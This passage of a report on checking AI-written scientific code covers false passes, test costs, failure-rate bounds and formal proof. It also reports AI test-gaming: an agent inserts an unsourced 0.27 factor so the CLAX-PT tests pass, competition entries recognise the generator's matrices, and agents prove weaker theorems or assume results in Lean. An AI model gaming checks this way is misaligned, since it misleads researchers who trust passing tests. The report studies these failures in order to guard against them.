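The screen therefore rejected far more good programs than it admitted bad ones. In the first set, 54 of the 63 rejected good programs had failed their own tests. When Usami and colleagues replaced those 54 programs with reference solutions, 53 of the solutions also failed, so most of these failures came from the tests or how they were run. In 23 cases, the tests imported the program from a file that didn't exist. Two other answers contained tests that required different results from the same function call.

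Making the missing file available to the tests raised the number of admitted Qwen programs from 80 to 100 in the first set and from 83 to 98 in the second. Of the 35 added programs, 34 passed the independent tests. But returning the first admitted program for each exercise still gave a correct one for 29 of the 32 exercises in both sets.

In the first set, the extra programs all belonged to exercises where every admitted program was already correct. If k of n admitted programs are correct, a random choice among them is correct with probability k/n. Adding m correct programs changes this to (k + m)/(n + m), which is still 1 when k = n. Admitting more programs therefore may not help someone who needs only one program per task, though it is useful for collecting programs, for example as training data.

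The audit also allows a comparison with hardly any screening. These are the combined results for both models and both sets, with the original way of running the tests:

| Program returned | Correct | Wrong | None returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one that compiles | 116 | 12 | 0 |
| First one admitted by the screen | 109 | 9 | 10 |

The screen led to three fewer wrong programs and seven fewer correct ones. This may still be worthwhile in research, where a wrong program can do more harm than having to ask again. The exercises were easy, though, and most candidates were correct, so the trade-off could be quite different for scientific code. The audit also ran each program only on the tests that came with it, so it doesn't measure how well CodeT's comparison across candidates would have done.

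## What tests and candidates cost, and when more of them stop helping

Running each of ten candidates on fifty tests takes 500 runs. The rod solver finishes that many in seconds, but a large simulation could take months. However long the runs take, adding candidates and tests eventually stops improving the result.

### Five kinds of cost

The cost of a checked program has five parts:

- tokens for the candidates, including any repairs
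- tokens for the tests
- test runs, up to one for every pair of candidate and test
- full-scale runs of the finished program
- expert time for working out or checking expected answers

If N candidates cost c each, K tests cost t each to write, and one test run costs r, the first three parts come to

Nc + Kt + NKr.

The last term multiplies candidates by tests, so it grows fastest, but it stays small for short programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which presents a method of generating tests for programming contests, reports that checking a candidate took 5.1 seconds of processor time on average. Its problems average 39 tests each, and checking stops at the first failure.

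Expert time can be the largest cost. An expert needs an estimated 8 hours for one of LQCDMaster's difficult calculations, which would cost $800 at $100 an hour.

### Recorded costs

Hamdi and colleagues recorded the cost of their agents' 85 runs on the finite element tasks. The last two columns show the total cost divided by the number of runs and by the number of correct programs.

| Set-up | Total | Correct programs | Per run | Per correct program |
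|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 | $38.54 | 73 | $0.45 | $0.53 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 | $74.15 | 72 | $0.87 | $1.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra as coder, Claude Fable 5.1 as tester | $65.72 | 79 | $0.77 | $0.83 |

With the same model, OpenHands cost nearly twice as much as SimpleAgent and produced one fewer correct program. SimpleAgent was also cheaper with the other five models. The coder and tester are harder to compare with either agent because they used Astra and Fable, which cost at least twice as much per token as Opus 5. The coder and tester may have cost more because of those prices rather than the extra testing.

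Three SimpleAgent runs with Opus 5 would cost about $1.36 and produce at least one correct program 96.5% of the time, but someone would still have to identify it. The coder and tester return a single program for $0.77, and it is correct 93% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues report that AutoReproduce cost an average of $1.87 per experiment with o3-mini. That figure probably covers only model calls, and the experiments also needed time on A100 graphics processors. The figure isn't comparable with the finite element costs because AutoReproduce's tasks were larger and its model was older.

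### The limit set by false passes

Suppose that 30% of candidates are correct, and that 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones pass the tests. Then 0.95 × 30% = 28.5% of all candidates are correct and pass, and 0.20 × 70% = 14% are wrong and pass. The first candidate to pass is therefore correct with probability 28.5/42.5, or 67%.

In general, let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, τ the share of correct programs that pass and f the share of wrong programs that pass. Then

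P(correct, given that it passes) = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

On a harder task where only 5% of candidates are correct, 20% of the programs that pass the same tests are correct (4.75/23.75).

Sampling more candidates raises the chance that at least one passes, which is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s = τp + f(1 − p). It doesn't change the 67% or the 20%. The table shows what happens when the system returns the first candidate to pass.

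| Candidates | 30% correct: returns a correct program | 30% correct: returns a wrong one | 5% correct: returns a correct program | 5% correct: returns a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 14.0% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 26.7% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 32.8% | 18.7% | 74.7% |
| No limit | 67.1% | 32.9% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

On the hard task, going from one candidate to ten adds 14 percentage points of correct programs and 56 points of wrong ones.

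Better tests raise the limit. For 95% of passing programs to be correct, the tests can accept at most 2.1% of wrong programs on the easier task and 0.26% on the harder one. Rejecting correct programs matters less because more sampling can make up for it. If the tests accepted only 80% of correct programs, the 67% limit would fall to 63%.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued against the hope that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its code passed the tests. Their first experiment used the HumanEval and MBPP exercises, which have only a few tests each. They generated at least 50 programs per exercise with each model, then ran those that passed the original tests through much larger test suites.

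Weaker models had a larger share of false passes. For several of them, a program that passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, and no amount of sampling could make up the difference. In one false pass, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to integers. The original tests contained only integers, so they couldn't reveal the error.

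In the second experiment, a correct program scored 1, finding nothing scored 0, and a false pass carried a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

The number of useful attempts is limited because easy tasks usually pass early, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. The chance that a passing program is correct therefore falls with each attempt across a set of tasks, though it stays the same for any one task. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results, in which 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt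 fails, the task is probably hard, and a program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. For a program that first passes on the third attempt, the figure is 42%.

Another attempt is worthwhile only if a program that passes the tests is likely enough to be correct. If an incorrect program that passes does C times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability that a passing program is correct must exceed C/(1 + C), which is 50% for C = 1 and 80% for C = 4. In research, C could be large because a wrong result may mislead later work.

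The experiments used models that are now old, and much of the effect came from exercises with weak tests. The best number of attempts varied, and was much higher for some models when false passes did little harm. People wrote the tests, and Stroebl and colleagues left generated tests for later work. They expected that generated tests might make matters worse, because such tests can also reject correct programs.

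### Later results

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found on both sets of exercises and on a set of contest problems that a wrong program is more likely to pass the tests if it comes from a stronger model. This is compatible with the first experiment by Stroebl and colleagues, which measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. That share can still be higher for a weaker model, because it writes more wrong programs. Iyengar also proves that, with N candidates, false passes lower the chance of returning a correct program by at most N times the average false-pass rate. If 1% of wrong programs pass, the loss with five candidates is at most five percentage points. If many tasks have tests that almost no wrong program passes, the highest success rate that sampling can reach is also high, and further candidates can keep helping for a long time.

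More checking can make the result worse. Suppose one call to a language-model judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, while a majority vote of many judges accepts 90% and 60%. If 30% of answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 46% to 39%, because the vote accepts half again as many wrong answers but only an eighth more correct ones. Iyengar found this pattern on one set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

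Extra tests can also be redundant, since a large test suite may repeat the same few checks. In an experiment described in *HARDTESTGEN*, removing 60% of the official tests from 500 contest problems lowered the share of accepted programs that were correct by only 0.63%. Removing the same proportion of the paper's own tests, which were designed to be harder, lowered it by 5.94%.

### Whether tests help agents solve software problems

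In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined whether it is worth having agents write their own tests. They ran six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Each model worked as an agent that could use a command line and choose whether to write tests.

Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of the issues and wrote new test files for 83%, while GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% and wrote new test files for 0.6%. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests. Each model wrote tests at fairly similar rates for the issues it resolved and those it didn't.

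Chen and colleagues then asked two models to write at least one new test file per issue, and told two others, which usually wrote tests, not to write any.

| Model | Instruction | Resolved before | Resolved after | Change in input tokens | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% | +20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% | −2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49% | −43% |
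| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −33% | −14% |

The instructions changed whether the agent wrote a test in 37% to 75% of the issues, depending on the model. None of the differences in the number of issues resolved was statistically significant, but the savings for Kimi and DeepSeek were large and clear.

The study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from writing tests. Kimi lost 56 solutions and gained 43 when it stopped writing them, and DeepSeek lost 57 and gained 48. Both results are compatible with a true loss of about six percentage points from stopping, or with a small gain. A user who pays little for tokens might reasonably keep the tests.

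The agents also used the files largely to see what the code did, rather than as unit tests that compare output with an expected answer. Claude Opus 4.5's files averaged about 25 statements that printed a value and five that checked one.

This result applies only partly to scientific code. The projects in SWE-bench Verified already had human-written tests, which the agents could run regardless of their instructions. A new simulation usually has no tests, so removing the agent's own could leave no check except whether the program runs. Tests also help less when a model has memorized the fix, and OpenAI has argued that the benchmark has become hard to interpret, partly because models may have seen its solutions in training.

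The finding that the number of tests matters little agrees with the finite element study, where every agent that submitted a wrong program had done some checking. Chen and colleagues also looked for issues where tests might matter and found eight. That is too few to establish a pattern, but most were small errors that depended on edge cases or precise expected behaviour, as many errors in numerical code do.

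### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a scientist has three candidates and some tests, and $50 left to spend. At invented but plausible prices, the money buys one of the following:

- 100 more candidates at $0.50 each
- 50 more tests at $1 each, on new inputs, which catch nine tenths of the wrong programs that slip through gaps in the tests
- half an hour of an expert's time, for one trusted answer that catches nine tenths of the wrong programs that make the same mistake as the tests

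Which is best depends on why wrong programs pass. In the first two rows of the table, 30% of candidates are correct and the tests accept 20% of wrong ones. In the third row, only 5% of candidates are correct, but the tests accept just 0.1% of wrong ones. The tests accept 95% of correct programs in every row. Each cell gives the chance of returning a correct program, then the chance of returning a wrong one.

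| Situation | Spend nothing | More candidates | More tests | Trusted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests have gaps | 54%, 27% | 67%, 33% | 62%, 3% | 54%, 27% |
| The tests contain the same mistake as the programs | 54%, 27% | 67%, 33% | 54%, 27% | 62%, 3% |
| Hard task, good tests | 14%, 0.3% | 97%, 2% | 14%, 0% | 14%, 0% |

Adding tests is more useful than getting a trusted answer when the existing tests cover too few cases and a reference implementation can supply the new expected answers. For example, if the rod solver's tests all use α = 1, a test with α = 2 covers a case they miss. But if the tests expect 0.61 because the model that wrote them halved the diffusivity, as the programs do, a trusted answer is more useful, since fifty more tests from the same model could repeat that mistake.

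Sampling more candidates is clearly the best option in the third row, where correct programs are rare and the tests can distinguish them from wrong ones. In the first two rows, it yields the most correct programs but also ten times as many wrong ones as the best alternative, so it is the better choice only if the harm from a false pass is less than about 15% of the value of a correct program.

It is sensible to improve the tests first and then sample a few more candidates. Once the right improvement to the tests has cut the share of wrong programs that pass from 20% to 2%, seven more candidates, for $3.50, raise the chance of returning a correct program from 62% to 93%. The chance of returning a wrong one rises only from 3% to 4.5%.

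Nobody knows p, τ and f in advance, so Iyengar estimates them from a small pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task on tasks with known answers, and then calculates the best split. On other tasks, the chosen split came within 0.8 percentage points of the best one in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. A laboratory would have to obtain a few trusted answers for the pilot before it could plan this way.

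*Interaction Scaling* (2026) seems to favour using more tokens to write programs. It divided 10,000 tokens between writing, running and reviewing code on 15 hard coding tasks. Giving at least half the tokens to writing solved 14 tasks, while the worst split, which gave most of them to review, solved one. But with such a small total, a small share may be too few tokens to write a complete program. The result shows that a reviewer can't make up for missing code, but it gives little evidence about budgets large enough for both.

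### When each test is a long simulation

All these calculations assume that test runs are cheap. Suppose each test is a one-hour simulation on a machine that costs $2 an hour. Ten candidates at $0.50 each cost $5 to write, but running 20 tests on all of them takes 200 hours and costs $400. Even free candidates would reduce the $405 total by only $5. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery with AI, calls such a search verification-limited, because its speed depends on checking candidates rather than generating them.

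Running short tests first can remove most wrong candidates. If three of the ten are correct, and 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones pass short tests on a coarse grid, about four candidates remain on average, and the long tests take 85 hours instead of 200. Testing the remaining candidates one at a time and stopping at the first to pass every long test saves more time. If each wrong program fails one of its first long tests, the total should be little more than 20 hours.

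*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) supports using quick filters. On contest problems, a small random selection of tests removed wrong programs about as well as any other selection of the same size, because the wrong programs tended to fail many tests. The programs came from small models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Stronger models' errors may show up in only a few cases, so a quick filter may miss more of them.

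The running time of convergence studies grows especially fast. For the rod, halving the spacing and quartering the time step multiplies the work by eight. In three dimensions, the same refinement multiplies it by 32, because there are eight times as many points and four times as many time steps. If the coarsest grid takes one minute, three grids take 1 + 32 + 1,024 minutes, or nearly 18 hours. With an exact or manufactured solution, two grids are enough for one estimate of the order, which takes 33 minutes.

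Covering more settings also multiplies the runs. A program with three kinds of boundary, three materials and two shapes has 18 combinations, so testing them all takes 18 hours at an hour each. Nine well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings, such as each material with each boundary. They can miss an error that appears only with one combination of all three, so the scientist should add any combination that the planned research will use.

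## What a passing test suite allows one to conclude

A passing test suite shows that one version of the program, run in one software environment, produced outputs that met the tests' checks on the tested inputs. Any broader conclusion requires further assumptions or evidence.

Whether a program passes its tests can also depend on the software environment. When Hu and colleagues corrected SciCode, they ran every generated program with two sets of versions of NumPy and SciPy, Python's main numerical libraries. For each model, 7 to 9 of the 287 subproblems would have counted as failures only because of the library versions.

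### Untested inputs

For any finite set of tests, some wrong program passes them all. A function that returns 0.3727 for α = 1 at time 0.1 and for α = 2 at time 0.05, and zero otherwise, would pass both of the rod's midpoint tests. Few programs are that bad, but many contain branches that their tests never run.

If the set of inputs is small enough, a tester can check them all. DNA has 64 three-letter codons, so 64 tests cover every valid input of a function that translates one codon into an amino acid. A function of a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and testing them all takes about 72 minutes at a million tests per second. For a 64-bit number, it would take about 585 years even at a billion tests per second. For a pass to show that the function is correct, the tester also needs the right answer for every input, and the output must not depend on anything else, such as an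 earlier call.

Knowing how the code works can let a few tests support a conclusion about many inputs. With α, the grid and the time step fixed, the rod solver only multiplies temperatures by constants and adds them, so each final temperature is a weighted sum of the starting ones. With ten intervals and both ends at zero, nine tests that each warm one interior point determine all the weights, and therefore the solver's result for every starting profile, apart from rounding. Drawing this conclusion requires confirming from the code that the solver computes weighted sums.

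### A bound from random tests

Random tests allow a statistical conclusion. Let θ be the program's failure rate, the probability that it gives a wrong output on an input drawn at random from some distribution. If the tests are independent draws from that distribution and catch every wrong output, all n of them pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the chance of a run without failures would be less than 5%. After such a run, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the bound. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small, the bound is roughly 3/n.

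| Random tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% is not the probability that the program is correct. A program that fails on one input in a hundred would still pass 27 random tests 76% of the time. Calculating a probability for the failure rate requires assuming how likely each rate was before testing. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that include such an assumption. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, 27 passes make it 95% probable that the rate is below 10.1%, almost the same bound.

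The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. With 20 intervals and a time step of 0.001, the rod solver is stable for every diffusivity α between 0.1 and 1, so random tests in that range would all pass even though the solver is unstable at α = 2. The bound also assumes that the checks catch every wrong output. If they catch only half, the bound doubles, to 21% for 27 tests.

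### Hand-picked tests and selected programs

In the finite element study, the solver that Fable wrote and Astra tested passed 27 tests, but the 10.5% bound on the failure rate doesn't apply to it. The bound requires a random sample of inputs, and Astra chose its tests to find faults. Such tests can be much better than random ones at finding faults, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The bound also doesn't apply because Fable had revised the solver in response to some of the tests.

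Choosing among candidates causes a similar problem. A program that fails on 10% of inputs has a 5.8% chance of passing 27 random tests. If ten candidates each fail on a different, unrelated 10% of inputs, the chance that at least one passes all 27 tests is 45%, and with 50 candidates it is 95%. The tester would then keep a program that fails on 10% of inputs because it passed every test.

If the tester fixed N candidates before running any tests, the bound can be corrected to

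1 − (0.05/N)^(1/n),

which is 17.8% for ten candidates and 27 tests. Repairs are harder to allow for, because each new version depends on earlier test results. The simplest solution is to draw fresh random tests after choosing the final program. If it fails one and the agent repairs it, the next version needs another fresh set.

A competition in the summer of 2026 illustrates the danger. Entrants wrote fast programs for graphics processors to compute a QR factorisation, a standard way of splitting a matrix into two simpler ones. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) audited the five best entries. The organisers had invited people to use coding agents, and one of the five entrants reported nearly 2,000 experiments with them in fifteen days.

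All five entries had passed the competition's 34 test cases. If these had been random tests of finished programs, the failure rate would be below 8.4%. Fountoulakis and colleagues ran the entries on 1,050 further cases from the competition's own generator, with the same accuracy checks. In order of rank, the entries failed 155, 46, 327, 3 and 357 of them, so three of the five had failure rates well above 8.4%. The further cases covered a wider mix of matrices than the competition did, which explains some of the difference. Four of the entries also contained code that recognised the generator's matrices. The competition's baseline, which was 107 times slower than the winner, passed every case.

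### Four questions

A claim that scientific software is correct can involve four separate questions:

| Question | For the rod | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code match the tests? | Is the solver's midpoint value within 0.005 of 0.3727? | Run the tests |
| Do the tests match the specification? | Does the specified equation give 0.3727? | Derive the expected values again, and try the tests on other correct programs and on seeded faults |
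| Does the specification match the paper or theory? | Did the paper hold the ends at zero or insulate them? | Compare the specification and the code with the paper |
| Does the theory fit the world? | Does a real rod cool like this? | Make measurements |

Running unit tests answers only whether the code matches the tests, which may contain the same wrong equation as the program.

Even a perfect solver for the intended equation can give a wrong prediction. A real rod, for example, may also lose heat through its sides. If this loss alone would lower the temperature at a rate equal to the temperature itself, the midpoint temperature at time 0.1 would be 0.337 instead of 0.373. No test derived from the original heat equation could reveal this error.

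In data analysis too, code can work correctly and still lead to a false conclusion. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) had two agents analyse the same American health survey with opposite instructions. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no connection. Both succeeded with choices that an epidemiologist could defend, reaching p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855 respectively. Both programs could have passed every unit test. Fa and Culjak recommend using agents to look for analyses that would overturn a result, but they argue that only new experiments can settle a question like this one.

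### What the tests missed in CLAX-PT

Code can pass its tests without matching the theory it is meant to implement, as happened during the development of CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising Claude Code as it wrote the program over 12 working days. The tests existed before the code, and their expected answers came from an established program, CLASS-PT.

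The agent solved ten of the 15 documented problems by comparing its numbers with CLASS-PT's and correcting the differences. Most of these were transcription or convention errors, such as storing a matrix in the wrong order. It solved two more after Nguyen noticed that some results had the wrong magnitude, which comparing the curves' shapes had not revealed.

Another problem required a redesign. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the distribution of galaxies, and the galaxies' motions blur it. In maps that infer distance from redshift, the amount of blurring depends on the direction of view, but the agent had chosen a design that treated all directions alike. The agent spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting coefficients, and each change improved one output while worsening another. When Nguyen asked it to reconsider the design, without mentioning the physics,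 it kept the design. After Nguyen named the missing effect, it rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the worst errors fell from 86% to about 2%.

Two of the nine outputs still failed. The agent multiplied one term by an adjustable factor, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought every error below 1%, so all the tests passed. It had chosen 0.27 only for that reason, and the number came from neither CLASS-PT nor any derivation. Nguyen rejected the factor, which was the fourth intervention. The fifth was to identify the correct formula, which applied the direction-dependent blurring to this term as well. The fix took three lines and needed no adjustable number.

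The project already prohibited fudge factors and required testing with several sets of cosmological parameters, but neither rule stopped the agent. A more direct safeguard is to require a source for every constant in the program, just as for every expected value in the tests.

This was one project with one physicist, who relied partly on memory to decide who had solved what. Nguyen accepts that a count of 13 or 14 problems would also be defensible. Nguyen intervened mainly when the agent was stuck, so the record doesn't show how often an expert's advice would have made things worse.

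### Finding mismatches between a paper and its code

Language models can help compare a program with the paper it is based on, but they miss many mismatches. In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches from GitHub issues and from published attempts to reproduce papers, mostly in AI. In one, the paper described two unrestricted quantities in a neural network, but the code restricted both to values between 0 and 1. When 22 models were given each paper with its code and asked to list the mismatches, the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 (46.7%).

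The models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step described in the paper, and worst at noticing when the code contained an important step that the paper never mentioned. A reader can look for each described step in the code, but an important unmentioned step is hard to tell apart from the many routine details that papers leave out.

In a closer check of 20 papers, 95% of the mismatches reported by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88% of those reported by GPT-5 were real, but the models found only 41% and 51%, respectively, of the 129 known mismatches. A reported mismatch is therefore worth investigating, but finding none is only weak evidence that the code matches the paper. Newer models may find more. The benchmark also excludes ordinary bugs, so its scores don't measure how well a model finds errors such as a mistyped coefficient.

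### Automated audits

An audit can also check whether a reported number came from the program. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) includes this check as one of three scientific tasks for an automated auditor. Dong started with 74 programs that had passed SciCode's tests and gave each a run log, a results file and a short report, then made a clean and a faulty version of each set of files. In 49 of the faulty sets, the files were inconsistent with each other. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into every file.

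| Method | Inconsistent files (49) | Same wrong number throughout (25) | Clean sets flagged (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing each number to its source | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, four readings | 49 | 23 | 12 |

Tracing numbers catches an error only if the files disagree. The model usually found the consistent errors by calculating the result from the code and the inputs. In one case it got 1 where the report gave 1,000. Its score on the inconsistent files is less informative, because its prompt included the findings of the tracing check. Of its 12 flags on clean sets, eight pointed to real mistakes in how Dong had built the sets, and four were wrong.

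Running the programs again exposed 70 of the 74 faults. The other four involved results close to zero, where NumPy's default comparison accepts any difference of up to about 10⁻⁸. If the true result is 10⁻¹² and the report gives 10⁻⁹, the report is wrong by a factor of a thousand but still passes. A relative tolerance, or an absolute one scaled to the expected result, would help. Running a program again also can't detect a fault in the program itself, because a faulty program returns the same wrong number.

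A model that reads the code could in principle find such faults, but its verdicts were unreliable in Dong's study of scientific code. The model read each program eight times without seeing any tests. When asked about the specific step the program was meant to carry out, it flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones. If 30% of programs were faulty, more than half of the flagged programs would be correct, and 15% of the unflagged ones would be faulty. Some of the supposedly faulty programs may have been correct, since SciCode's tests contain errors.

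Of 140 faulty data tables, simple rules based on the data's documentation caught 92, a model that read the files caught 65, and the two together caught 112. The model caught some mixed units and swapped columns that the rules missed, but none of the tables with duplicated rows or shuffled values. All of these audits used small files and mostly planted faults, so the rates could be quite different for a large research project.

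### What formal proof adds

A proof can cover every input that meets its assumptions. Consider the rod solver with both ends at zero and αΔt/Δx² no larger than ½. Each new temperature is then an average of old ones with no negative weights, so a step can't enlarge the errors already present. It can only add its own approximation error. Adding these up shows that, in exact arithmetic, the error at time t is at most

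t · (Δt·M₂/2 + αΔx²·M₄/12),

where M₂ and M₄ are the largest sizes of ∂²u/∂t² and ∂⁴u/∂x⁴. For α = 1 and a starting temperature of sin(πx), both equal π⁴. With ten intervals and a time step of 0.001, the bound at time 0.1 is 0.013. The actual midpoint error is about 0.0012, so the bound is loose, but it holds at every point of the rod and for every solution whose derivatives stay within the same limits. The solver with half the diffusivity returns an error of 0.24, so no valid proof could give it this bound.

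The argument so far concerns a formula, but the program could still implement it wrongly or lose accuracy through rounding. In *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011), Boldo, Clément and colleagues used Coq, software that checks every step of a proof, to resolve both problems for a C program that simulates sound waves in one dimension. *Trusting Computations* (2012) gives the resulting bound on the sum of the approximation and rounding errors, provided the exact solution is smooth enough. The proof took several months of work and over 16,000 lines of Coq for a program of a few tens of lines.

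AI has made such proofs much faster to produce. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) had agents turn written proofs into proofs that a computer can check in Lean, a system similar to Coq. Codex proved the standard formulas for approximating second derivatives on two- and three-dimensional grids in ten minutes. Claude proved eight of 11 results about a widely used method for solving linear equations in three hours, and Aristotle, a system specialised in mathematics, proved the other three in six hours.

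The agents sometimes proved the wrong thing. For a more accurate grid formula, Codex replaced a theorem about several variables with the easier one-variable version. When no explicit rule forbade it, Claude assumed statements that it should have proved. Lean accepts such a proof because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Tekriwal and colleagues therefore leave it to experts to check the statement of each theorem. If the statement for the rod contained ½α instead of α, an agent could prove that the faulty solver is correct.

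Lean can also serve as the programming language. *LeanBET* (2026) describes a program that calculates surface areas. Its code and specification are both written in Lean, which avoids errors in translating between two languages. But Lean's main library still lacks much of the mathematics such projects need. Fountoulakis and colleagues found that only 13 of its about 182,000 theorems and lemmas concern the accuracy or convergence of numerical methods.

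A proof also guarantees nothing when its assumptions fail. If one half of the rod starts hot and the other half cold, the derivatives at the jump have no finite limit, and the error bound above is useless. And a proof about the heat equation can't show whether the paper used that equation or whether a real rod obeys it.

### The acceptance record

A claim of correctness should come with a record that lets others see the evidence for it. Hans and Bilionis's replication workflow is a useful model. For each result, it stores the command that produced it, the configuration, the random seed, and a hash of the code (a short string that changes if anyone edits the file). The agent has to write down the rule for accepting a result before judging it, and failed runs stay in the record.

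For tested software, the record should also include how well the tests caught seeded faults, how many candidates the agent tried, and which conditions nobody tested. An example for the rod solver might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The midpoint temperature is within 0.5% of the exact solution for a rod that starts at sin(πx), with both ends at zero |
| Code version | Hash of the solver file that was tested |
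| Environment | Versions of Python and NumPy, type of processor |
| Source of expected values | e^(−απ²t), derived from the heat equation by a person who had not seen the code |
| Tolerance | 0.5%, fixed before the first run |
| Hand-picked tests | α = 1 at time 0.1 and α = 2 at time 0.05, both passed |
| Seeded faults | Five of five caught, one equivalent mutant left out |
| Candidates | Five sampled, four passed the hand-picked tests, first of these kept without repairs |
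| Fresh random tests | 300 after the choice, with α from 0.1 to 1 and times up to 0.1, no failures, so a failure rate below 1% in this range at 95% confidence |
| Constants without a source | None |
| Untested conditions | Insulated or heated ends, varying diffusivity, other starting temperatures, time steps longer than Δx²/(2α) |
| Comparison with measurements | None |
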